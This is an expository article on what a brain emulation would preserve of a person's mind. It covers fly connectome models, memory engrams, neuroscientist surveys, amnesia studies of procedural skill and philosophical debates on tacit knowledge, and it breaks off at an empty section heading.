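# What a brain emulation would keep of a person's mind, and whether the sayable part can be separated from the rest

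## What a brain emulation is and what a mind contains

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of one particular brain, closely enough that the model behaves as the brain would and for the same reasons. Many of the scientists working towards such models want to use them to study how circuits of neurons produce perception, memory and decisions, or to test treatments without a patient. Others hope for "mind uploading", the transfer of a person's mind into a computer. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the existing models of animal brains are rough. But researchers in neuroscience, neurology and philosophy can already study what such a copy would keep of a person's mind. A person can describe some of what is in her mind, but it also contains a good deal that she has never described, including some things she could not describe if she tried.

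### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), distinguishes simulation from emulation, two words people often use interchangeably. It follows a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation, given the same inputs and starting conditions as the original, produces the same outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them. An emulation produces the same outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Max Schons, who led the survey, said in an Allen Institute article of May 2026 that large language models are in a sense brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour on an architecture unlike the brain's. A language model trained on one person's diary would be a simulation of that person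 for the same reason.

Simulation and emulation differ in how they handle unfamiliar situations. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from March 2026, compares a weather simulation with software that emulates an old games console. The weather model predicts next week fairly well but then drifts from the real weather, because it approximates the atmosphere coarsely. The console emulator recreates the logic of the original hardware, so games run as they did on the console, even in situations nobody tested.

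The definition leaves the level of detail open, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor copy. Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by how well the model's predictions match the living original. They grade models on the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, the capacity of connections to change, and several other scales. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. A copy of a person could lose some of what her mind contains if the chosen level is too coarse. If a memory depends on a finer feature of her cells, the model will lack that memory however many neurons it has.

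Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that an emulation's goal determines which functions its builders must copy faithfully and which they may replace. Someone who wants to predict a fly's feeding reflex can replace many functions. The foundation argues that outward behaviour may not be enough to judge whether an upload has succeeded, because an upload is also meant to preserve thoughts, memories and feelings.

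### The three steps

The first step is to record activity in a living brain. Researchers use fluorescent indicators and microscopes to follow thousands of neurons at once, or insert electrodes to record the precise timing of electrical signals from fewer cells. They can also test a neuron's effects with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Ordinary hospital brain scans are too coarse to pick out single neurons. Researchers use the recordings first to set the model's parameters and later to check its output.

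The next step, mapping, destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopy shows little about the molecules at each connection, which help determine how strong the connection is. Newer methods that swell the tissue can preserve some of this information.

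The last step is to run a model. Each neuron gets an equation and each connection a strength. In the simplest common scheme, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, a cell accumulates incoming current, loses some of it over time, fires when it reaches a threshold and then resets. A widely used fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, works this way. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, every neuron in it has the same threshold and time constant, and the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

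w_ij = g · A_ij

where A_ij is the number of synapses (contact points) from j to i, with a plus sign for excitatory connections and a minus sign for inhibitory ones, and g is a single constant for the whole brain that the team found by trial and error. Researchers can test such a model against recordings that they did not use in building it, or put it in charge of a virtual or robotic body and compare the behaviour with the animal's.

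### What exists in worms, flies, fish and mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped roughly ten individual brains. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models that reproduce simple sensing and a realistic zigzag crawl. But even in this small brain, signals often travel differently from what the wiring predicts, because some of them pass outside the synapses. One team found this by activating neurons with light and measuring the effect across 23,433 pairs of cells.

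Recordings of larval zebrafish have the best coverage, capturing about 80% of the brain at once, but much more slowly than neurons fire. No team has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal simultaneously. Several teams have imaged whole zebrafish brains finely enough to see synapses, and in 2025 they were still correcting the reconstructions. Most fish models cover one circuit, such as the one that holds the eyes steady. In the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 of the brain's 70 million neurons. In humans, it is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, where people have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons.

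Mapping is furthest along in the fruit fly. A consortium completed the map of a female's brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and some 50 million synapses. In September 2026, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), an international group published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and the connections through the neck intact. The 2025 survey had already counted a preliminary version. Because the map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, a modeller can now follow a path from eye to leg.

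When researchers switch on the sugar-sensing neurons in Shiu's model, activity spreads through the network until it reaches a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The model also predicts which neurons in between should take part. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an assessment in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that when the team activated those neurons in live flies, some predictions held and others failed. That is a real success for a model that takes only the layout and the number of contacts from measurement. Software inferred from images which chemical messenger each synapse uses, and the modellers assigned everything else.

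A much larger claim followed in March 2026, when the chief executive of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems announced, "We’ve uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published days later, describes a more modest result. Eon had joined Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from brain to body and translated it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate fly movement carried out these instructions. The engineers chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand. The system largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

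The critics have the stronger case. The March essay points out that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. A team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination until it walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceding that his company's fly is "not a full blown copy". A fly-like walk on a screen is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain, let alone what a particular fly had learned. The later demonstrations built on the male connectome do not change this. Mineault looked at the ones whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

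Other announcements concern future work. TPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) describes a plan by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia to map and record the whole brain of *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult. A Stanford project aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), but the scientists have yet to collect the training data and expect to need five years. A model trained to match brain recordings would count as a simulation under the definitions above unless it also reproduced the causes of the activity. Researchers quoted by the Allen Institute estimate that human emulation is a few decades away.

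Even if fly models improve, their success may not carry over to people. Flies' brains closely resemble one another, and Mineault notes that their wiring drives much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A generic model can therefore reproduce much of a fly's behavior without capturing anything peculiar to one fly, but a generic human model would leave out what makes someone a particular person. Carboncopies Foundation proposes testing whether an upload carries an individual's specific memories or synaptic strengths. Zanichelli and colleagues do not address this question, and their preface excludes both consciousness and the preservation of personality.

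### The contents of a mind

Psychologists divide memory into declarative memory, for events and facts that a person can usually state, and procedural memory, which shows in performance. A mind also has contents that fit neither category well. Below is a rough sorting of what a copy of a person would have to carry, with examples from a woman who cycles to work along a canal.

| Kind of content | Example from the ride | How it usually shows |
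|---|---|---|
| Event memories | A van nearly hit her at the bridge last Tuesday | She can recount it |
| Facts | The towpath floods in January | She can state it |
| Skills and habits | Keeping her balance; braking early at the bend | She does it |
| Sensory experience | The sound of tyres on wet planks | She recognises it when it recurs |
| Emotional dispositions | A dislike of vans | What she avoids, and how tense she becomes |
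| Momentary state of mind | Half a thought about dinner, tired legs | Mostly gone within minutes |

One incident can leave traces in several rows. The near miss left her with a story, a habit of braking earlier, and a dislike of vans. She could in principle lose the story and keep the other two.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the standard statement of how little of this people can put into words. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His example was a familiar face, which a person can pick out among thousands without being able to say how. But he noted that police had begun to give witnesses collections of pictured noses, mouths and other features to choose from, which let them convey much that they could not have described. What a person can communicate therefore depends on the medium, and people may be able to draw, gesture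 or demonstrate what they cannot say.

A second distinction concerns consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1995 that the word covers two things. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be in a mental state. Access consciousness is the availability of a content for reasoning, speech and deliberate action. The two usually occur together, but Block thought one could occur without the other. For example, someone deep in conversation may realise at noon that a drill has been running outside for some time. On Block's reading, she was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Other philosophers reply that she had faint access to the noise all along, or that she did not experience it until she noticed it, and the example does not settle which reading is right.

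### Three ways for content to stay untold

"Non-communicable" can mean at least three things, and arguments about copied minds go wrong when they run them together.

Some content is communicable but never communicated. On Thursday, for example, the cyclist noticed that someone had painted a lock-keeper's door green. She could report this in a few words, but she never has and never will. It is absent only from the record, and a long enough interview would bring it out if she still remembered it.

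Other content is unsayable. She knows how her own bicycle feels when she stands on the pedals, and she would notice within seconds if a mechanic changed the handlebars. She is aware of this feel and can compare it with others, but she can't fully convey it in words. If she says the bicycle is "a bit loose at the front", a friend who cycles will learn something, but the description would fit many other bicycles. He would learn more by riding it, though she couldn't check that it felt the same to him.

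The third case is inaccessible content, which its owner cannot bring to mind. Polanyi's example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) is cycling. A rider who begins to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve pushes her upright again. For a given lean, the sharpness of the curve she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Something in her nervous system does the job of this rule, but most riders don't know the rule and couldn't state it if asked. An observer could discover it by filming her, or perhaps one day by examining her brain, and could then explain it to her, but she would not have reported it herself. Learning the formula also would not teach anyone to ride.

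Content can move between these categories. A photograph of the canal may bring back a memory that she could not reach before, and a wine taster learns words for differences that other people can only taste. Block's distinction applies differently to each category. She can access unsaid content and some of what is unsayable, since she can recognise and compare the feel of the bicycle. Inaccessible content lacks access by definition, but philosophers dispute whether any of it could still have a felt side.

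An emulation seems at first to treat all three alike. Suppose the cyclist tells a friend about the van. A lasting trace of the event, circuits that find the words and others that move her tongue together cause her sentence. A copy made from records of her speech starts from the sentence, while an emulation rebuilds the causes, which then produce it. The same brain also holds her memory of the green door, the feel of the handlebars and whatever keeps her upright. The scan doesn't sort neurons by whether she ever spoke about what they store. It is therefore reasonable to presume at first that an emulation keeps unspoken content wherever the scan and the model capture its physical basis.

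That condition can fail, as it did with Eon's fly. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into coordinated steps. Eon's model had none of these neurons, so it did not keep the fly's skill of walking, and the virtual body supplied an imitation instead. Viewers could not tell this from the video. The momentary state of mind could be lost for a different reason, because mapping begins after death, when the brain's electrical activity has stopped. Even if a model captured every cause of what the cyclist says and does, it would remain an open question whether the ride still felt like anything to the model, because the definition of emulation covers only causes and outputs, not phenomenal consciousness.

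## What a scan must capture for memories to survive

A cyclist who nearly collided with a van can still describe it a week later. For an emulation of her brain to remember the van too, the near miss must have changed her brain in some lasting way. That change must survive her death and the chemical fixing of the tissue, show up in the scan, and affect how the emulation runs. The memory could be lost at any of these steps, and neuroscientists know much more about the early ones than the later ones.

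### From experience to engram

Her brain lost most details of the ride within minutes, and no scan can recover them. The memories that remained took longer to stabilize. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie note in *What are memories made of?* (2025) that drugs that block protein synthesis disrupt a memory when given during training or shortly afterwards, but have no effect on recall when given six or more days later. If she had died on the evening of the ride, the memory trace of the van might still have been incomplete.

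Neuroscientists call the lasting trace of a memory an engram. The modern search for engrams took off in 2012, when Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues made mice recall a particular fear. They had engineered the mice so that neurons active during a chosen period would start making a light-sensitive protein. During that period, the mice received electric shocks in one chamber. The team later put them in a different chamber, where nothing bad had happened, and shone light on the neurons that had made the protein in the hippocampus, a region mammals need for forming memories of events. The mice froze, which is a sign of fear.

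Other teams have since removed and added memories. In 2015, one group tagged the synapses in the motor cortex that had grown stronger while mice learned to stay on a turning rod. When the group used light to shrink those synapses, the mice lost much of what they had learned. In 2019, another group stimulated neurons for a smell together with neurons for reward or punishment. The mice later reacted to the real smell as if they had learned about it from experience.

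These experiments are strong evidence that particular sets of cells and synapses carry particular memories, since turning on the cells is enough to produce the behaviour and shrinking the synapses removes it. Several engram researchers went further in a 2016 review, declaring "a clear consensus" that memories sit in specific assemblies of synapses. But a mouse's freezing shows only that the fear came back, not whether the mouse also remembered the chamber. Switching on a whole neuron with light also works wherever in the neuron the memory lies, so it can't show whether the synapses store it. The erasure experiment is more specific because the light acted on single synapses, but the memory it erased was of a motor skill.

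### Memory after electrical silence

A scan of a dead brain can capture long-term memories only if they survive when neurons stop firing. The best human evidence that they do comes from heart surgery. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool the patient, stop the heart and blood flow, repair a major vessel and then rewarm the patient. A surgical review, *Cerebral Protection Strategies and Stroke in Surgery for Acute Type A Aortic Dissection*, puts the usual temperature at 16 to 19 °C and reports that the risk of stroke and death may rise once the arrest exceeds 30 to 40 minutes. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) reports that long-term memory and personality survive without major harm even though the brain's electrical activity stops for a time.

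McKenzie and his co-authors, several of whom work for organisations that preserve brains or promote the practice, add two kinds of evidence. Some avalanche victims whose hearts stopped in the cold have recovered with their memories and personality traits. Roundworms and slices of rabbit hippocampus have also kept signs associated with long-term memory after cryopreservation, which pauses even the movement of molecules.

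The brain is not always electrically silent during this surgery. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, followed 36 patients with a strip of electrodes across the forehead and obtained usable recordings from nine. Six had flat traces during the arrest, but the other three showed slow delta waves, typical of deep sleep. A forehead strip could also miss activity deep in the brain. Even so, a finely detailed pattern of firing is unlikely to persist in a cold brain with no blood supply, so the lasting record of memories is probably in the brain's structure.

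Surgery is a gentler test than slicing and imaging, however, because it leaves the tissue alive and the patient's own molecules restart it. Cold also disturbs the tissue's structure. Dendritic spines, the tiny knobs on which many synapses sit, disappear when researchers chill mature hippocampal tissue and come back when they warm it. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues write that the spines return in the same places, though the 2004 paper they cite reports in its title that spines "proliferate excessively upon rewarming". If spines also vanish in a surgical patient, something other than their positions must hold her memories while they are gone.

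### Rival sites for the trace

Several parts of a neuron change with learning, and they make different demands on a scan.

| Candidate site | What learning changes | What the scan would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Neurons form new synapses or lose old ones | Every contact between neurons |
| Synaptic strength | A synapse gains, loses or alters receptors | The receptors, or the synapse's size as a rough guide |
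| Intrinsic excitability | Ion channels change, so the neuron fires more or less readily | The ion channels in the cell's membrane |
| Molecules inside the cell | Proteins or DNA acquire chemical tags | The tags themselves |

Learning may also alter the insulation around nerve fibres or the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons. A single memory could be stored at several of these sites, and if one backed up another, a copy might keep the memory even if the scan missed one of them. These forms of storage don't depend on whether the person ever told anyone about the memory.

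Electron microscopy shows wiring well but reveals almost nothing about ion channels or chemical tags. McKenzie and colleagues therefore want preservation to keep the "biomolecule-annotated connectome", the wiring plus the molecules that affect how signals travel through it. Part of their reasoning is that people can recall an old memory in less than a second, and recall involves regions millimetres to centimetres apart, so it must rely on electrical signals passing along the connections. But the wiring may not store everything that recall needs, since a neuron's ion channels also affect where the signals go.

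The same authors argue that a scan could miss some molecules and still succeed. Levels of different molecules rise and fall together, so researchers could estimate the missing ones from the rest. This seems more likely to work for the typical properties of a cell type than for changes that learning made in a few of one person's cells. The forum essay *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* raises a related worry. It accepts that human learning mainly changes synapses, but argues that neurons also store some information in the nucleus, through changes in which genes are active. Even if this is a small part of memory, a model that ignored it might not behave like the original.

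### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors ran a survey between August and October 2024 to find out whether the consensus announced in the 2016 review was real. They wrote to people who had published on engrams or closely related brain mapping, and 33 of the 273 with working addresses replied (12.1%). They also wrote to researchers who had abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 279 of 3,830 replied (7.3%). The team offered the engram researchers $75 and the others $20. Of the 312 participants, 230 answered every compulsory question.

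With response rates this low, the sample may not represent the field. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have made it less likely to attract enthusiasts for brain preservation. Co-author Emil Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, whose field is preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them.

Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that the basis of long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details", though some of them hedged in their comments with phrases such as "wild speculation". Only 45.6% thought that someone could in principle read out even one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its biomolecules; 32.1% disagreed. Asked what else might be needed, 46.5%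 chose recordings of changing activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

Respondents also disagreed about how detailed the scan must be. Most thought that structures of about 500 nanometres matter and atomic detail does not. A majority said a scan must record the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. This seems to conflict with the 70.5%, although someone could hold both views, since receptors are molecules that help set the strength of a synapse. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the state of memory research with genetics, where biologists know that triplets of DNA letters specify the parts of a protein. Memory researchers agree that synapses are crucial but know of no equivalent to the triplet.

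The team then asked about a laboratory animal's brain after ideal aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which technicians fix the tissue chemically and then cool it with antifreeze agents for long-term storage. The median probability that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41%. That figure reflects disagreement rather than shared uncertainty, since few people gave an answer close to it and the answers clustered near 10% and 75%.

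The median estimate for a whole brain emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40% if modellers had activity recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had recordings from the same animal. The 22-point difference may overstate the value of these recordings, because the second question also stipulated that the map was fine enough to reach the scale at which the brain stores memories. A full emulation needs much more information than decoding a few memories does, yet the medians for the two were nearly equal, at 40% and 41%, which suggests that many respondents treated the matter as all or nothing.

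Specialists were no more confident than the rest. The engram researchers' median for decoding some memories was 30%, compared with 50% for the COSYNE group. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the survey included so few engram researchers that it could also have failed to detect a real difference.

The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated roundworm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Respondents gave a 10% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2055 for the worm, by 2045 and 2095 for the mouse, and by 2075 and 2200 for the human. The researchers quoted by the Allen Institute spoke of a few decades, so they are more optimistic than this sample.

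The team acknowledges that it did not ask about types of long-term memory separately, which is the most serious gap when the question is about copying a person. Someone who answered with passwords in mind might have given a different answer about balancing on a bicycle. So we can't tell from the 41%, 40% and 62% figures whether neuroscientists expect procedural memory to survive as well as declarative memory.

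Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, put a similar question to 334 US physicians in October 2025. They recruited 150 primary care physicians and 184 from other specialties through Sermo, an online platform for verified health professionals. They asked the physicians to imagine an elderly patient whose preservation began within minutes of cardiac arrest, and whose biopsies showed intact structure down to the synapses and the placement of key biomolecules. The physicians gave a median probability of 25.5% that enough of the information behind her memory and personality remained that revival might one day be possible. Because the scenario assumes that the preservation went well, their doubt must concern either how memory is stored or whether revival will be possible, and the question doesn't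 separate the two. Most physicians are also not experts on engrams, so their estimate should count for less than the neuroscientists'.

### Two networks with the same wiring

One reason to doubt that a static map is enough comes from mathematics. Suppose that one cell in the cyclist's brain responds to the bridge and another to the van, and that the near miss left a connection of strength 1 in each direction between them. Real memories involve many more cells, but two are enough to show the problem. At each step, a cell's activity is

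x_i(t+1) = min(10, g · Σ_j w_ij x_j(t))

where x_j(t) is the activity of cell j at step t, w_ij is the strength of the connection from j to i, and g is the gain, which determines how strongly a cell responds to a given input. No cell can exceed 10. The sight of the bridge sets the bridge cell to 1, and she recalls the van if the van cell reaches 5.

| Step | Active cell | Activity with g = 0.5 | Activity with g = 2 |
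|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bridge | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Van | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | Bridge | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | Van | 0.125 | 8 |
| 4 | Bridge | 0.0625 | 10 |

With a gain of 2, the bridge brings back the van at step 3, but with a gain of 0.5, the signal dies away and she remembers nothing. The two networks have identical wiring diagrams, so the diagram alone can't show whether she would remember the van. A map that counts synapses without measuring their strength has the same weakness, because the equation multiplies gain by strength.

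A recording can show which network it is. Someone who recorded only the bridge cell would find either 4 or 0.25 at step 2. That number is g², so she could work out the gain and predict the van cell without recording it. If the two cells had different gains, she would learn only the product of the gains and would need more data.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar apply this idea to larger networks in a conference abstract, *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They built "teacher" networks to stand in for real nervous systems. Two of these used wiring from fly connectomes, one from a circuit that controls movement in the larva and the other from the system an adult fly uses to track which way it is facing. They gave a "student" network the teacher's wiring but not the gains and other properties of the teacher's neurons. They then adjusted the student until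 it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons.

Given the wiring and recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons far better than chance. It failed without the wiring. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly how many independent patterns it contains, not on the number of neurons. That is encouraging for large brains, where Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings to remain limited for the foreseeable future. But a lifetime of human memories probably involves far more independent patterns than a fly's sense of direction. The teachers were also artificial networks whose equations the researchers knew, and no one yet knows the equations of a real brain.

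Modellers can sometimes manage without recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the fly's wiring and trained it on a visual task to fill in what the wiring left open. They found that this is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few others, as in real brains. The approach suits a circuit whose task the modeller knows, but nobody could write down such a task for the cyclist's memory of last Tuesday.

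The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* quotes Davy Deng, a doctoral student who takes the roundworm as proof that wiring is not enough. Scientists have had the worm's complete wiring diagram for years and still cannot emulate its brain activity. Deng wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Researchers could measure the missing properties once and reuse them if they are the same in every worm, but would need to measure them in each individual if experience changes them.

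### Flies in general and one fly in particular

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that Eon later joined to a virtual body. All its neurons share the same generic electrical properties, yet with the fly's real wiring, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made the proboscis motor neuron fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection weights at random, the motor neuron fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

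The team could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% agreed with the experiments. This figure is somewhat inflated because many of the predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types. The model predicted that 95 of them would have no effect on the proboscis, which was easy to get right because most neurons have none. Without the screen, the accuracy is 84%. Some of the correct predictions were surprising, though. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, and when the team switched them on in live flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often.

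One cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in live flies but not in the model. The team found signs that it works through a neuropeptide, a chemical signal that the model leaves out. The model also handles inhibition poorly, because its neurons are silent until excited, and an inhibitory cell cannot quieten a neuron that is already silent.

These results concern what flies have in common. The map came from one female and the experiments used other flies, so a correct prediction shows that the model captures a reflex of the species. If the mapped fly had learned to avoid a smell, her synapse counts might still hold some trace of that memory, but the experiments could not detect it. Any part of the memory stored in the excitability of particular neurons is missing from the model, because all the model's neurons are equally excitable.

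A test of individual memory would need a different design. Researchers could train some animals to avoid a smell, leave others untrained, map all of them and check whether only the models of trained animals avoid it. They would need several animals in each group because connection strengths and the properties of neurons already vary substantially between individuals, as *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents in a small neural circuit* notes. Zanichelli and his co-authors describe data of this kind, which combine structure and function from the same individual, as "exceptionally rare".

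A model can also keep old memories but be unable to form new ones. To form them, it needs rules for how experience changes its connections, and some of these rules work slowly. The forum essay gives the example of an animal that falls sick a few hours after a new taste and then avoids that taste. Chemical changes that start within half an hour of the taste and last for three to eight hours seem to link it to the later sickness. A modeller who studied those neurons for only a few seconds at a time would miss these changes. With the wrong rules, the cyclist's copy might still remember the van but form no lasting memory of its first day as a copy.

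### What stops when the brain stops

A static scan is most likely to miss working memory, the handful of things a person keeps in mind at one time. McKenzie and colleagues think that short-term memory depends more on passing states of brain cells, and they doubt that any current method can preserve it. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation halts the brain's activity and lets the electrical and chemical differences across cell membranes run down. Only 15.2% of the neuroscientists in the survey said that reading long-term memories might require measuring those differences. But if the cyclist was repeating a phone number to herself when the process began, the number would be lost unless it had already left a more stable trace.

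The model still needs a starting state. In the fly model, every neuron begins at rest. The builders of a human emulation would have to choose a more realistic state, perhaps modelled on a person waking up. Circulatory arrest offers only a partial comparison, because anaesthesia interrupts a patient's train of thought before the cooling starts. None of the 35 patients whom Ross and colleagues interviewed remembered the pictures or words that the team had presented during the arrest. Three named the right fruits when asked to guess, but these were an apple, a pear and a banana, which many people would guess anyway.

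Memories of the last few hours are harder to save than old memories but easier than the experience under way. If their traces consist of chemical tags and half-finished synapses, a scan with enough molecular detail might record them, and a model with the right chemistry might complete them. The sound of the planks under her tyres and her half-formed thought about dinner may exist only as a pattern of firing, which ends before the scan begins. Recordings that ran until that moment could in principle supply the pattern, but they would have to follow nearly every neuron as fast as it fires, which nobody has achieved in any animal.

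## Skills, habits and other knowledge that people cannot put into words

The 2024 survey of neuroscientists did not separate skills from other memories, but a copy might keep one and lose the other. The cyclist's memory of the van and her ability to stay upright depend on partly different brain structures. The best evidence is that people with amnesia can learn new skills without remembering that they practised them.

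### Learning a skill without remembering the lessons

In 1953, a surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a man known as H.M. to treat his severe epilepsy. H.M. had fewer seizures afterwards but could form almost no new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner later gave him a star with a double outline and asked him to draw a line between the two outlines while he could see his hand, the pencil and the star only in a mirror. He did 30 trials over three days, according to Atlantic OER's *Introduction to Memory*. He made fewer errors each day, although he never remembered doing the task and it did not seem familiar to him.

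Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) report in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* that H.M. kept his mirror-tracing skill for a year. Their patients could also trace a different pattern, so they had learned more than the shape of one star. Other people with amnesia can learn motor skills too. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 amnesic patients on following a moving target by hand, and all of them learned normally.

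In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire extended the finding from drawing to reading. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) describes the study. Eight amnesic patients and six healthy people read aloud sets of three nouns in mirror writing. Four of the patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. Everyone read five blocks of ten sets on three consecutive days and another block 13 weeks later. Half of the sets recurred throughout and the rest were always new. The patients sped up on the new sets as quickly as the healthy readers did, and still had the skill after 13 weeks. Both groups improved more on the recurring sets, but the patients gained less from the repetition and were poor at recognising the words.

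A 1984 study found the reverse pattern in Huntington's disease, which damages the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Patients with Huntington's were slow to learn mirror reading but recognised the words, whereas patients with Korsakoff's syndrome learned the skill but did not recognise the words. This is stronger evidence than H.M.'s case alone because it rules out the explanation that skills are simply easier to retain than facts. *Impairments in Episodic-Autobiographical Memory and Emotional and Social Information Processing in CADASIL* describes one exception, a man with damaged basal ganglia who seemed to read mirror writing normally, perhaps because of his high verbal intelligence.

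People can also have a purely mental skill without being able to state it. Oudman and colleagues review a study in which a man with Korsakoff's syndrome learned a procedure for squaring two-digit numbers. He could use it as well as healthy people could but couldn't say what it was, and he failed when a number required an exception to the usual steps.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, argue that psychologists have read too much into H.M.'s case. Someone told him what to do every time he sat down to draw, and he used that knowledge, even though he later forgot it. So the experiment doesn't show that he could have used the skill without knowing any facts about the task. The case of another patient, L.S.J., gives this view some support. According to Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*, she had lost much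 of her general knowledge but kept facts connected with her own skills in art, music, flying and driving. If skills do depend on such facts, a copy that had only the cyclist's procedural memory might balance well once told to get on and pedal, but not know how to set off by itself.

It is also unclear how H.M. improved. People automatically correct their reaching errors, but when they watch their hand in a mirror, these corrections tend to push it the wrong way. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* therefore treats how he improved without remembering a strategy as a puzzle.

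### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He rejected the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule. A person can consult a rule well or badly, so if doing it well required consulting another rule, she would need a third rule for that, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that intelligence can lie in the action itself. For him, knowing how to cycle was a set of dispositions to respond skilfully to things like wind, kerbs and wet leaves.

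Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, the cyclist knows how to ride because there is some way of riding that she knows to be a way for her to ride. They reject Ryle's regress argument because people constantly use knowledge without consulting it first. Someone who turns a doorknob uses her knowledge that this opens the door without thinking about it beforehand.

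One objection is that a beginner can watch someone ride a bicycle, know that "that is a way for me to ride", and still fall off. Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner lacks a "practical mode of presentation" of that way of riding. Roughly, she does not grasp it in the form that guides a rider's own movements. Critics have replied that grasping it in that form is just having the ability Ryle described.

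Ryle's view and Stanley and Williamson's view have similar consequences for most kinds of copy. On either view, a copy could store every true sentence about cycling and still not know how to ride. Ryle would say it lacked the dispositions, and Stanley and Williamson would say it lacked the practical grasp. A scan could also preserve know-how on both views, if it captured the physical state that guides the movements.

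Accounts of knowing how can differ over a copy with no body. Stanley and Williamson hold that a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play. By the same reasoning, an emulation of a pianist would know how to play without arms. If knowing how to play is just being able to play, the emulation would not know how. A follower of Ryle could instead say that it keeps a disposition to play if given suitable arms. The emulation would be the same under each description, so the dispute is partly about words, but there remains a practical question about which arms would be suitable.

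### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

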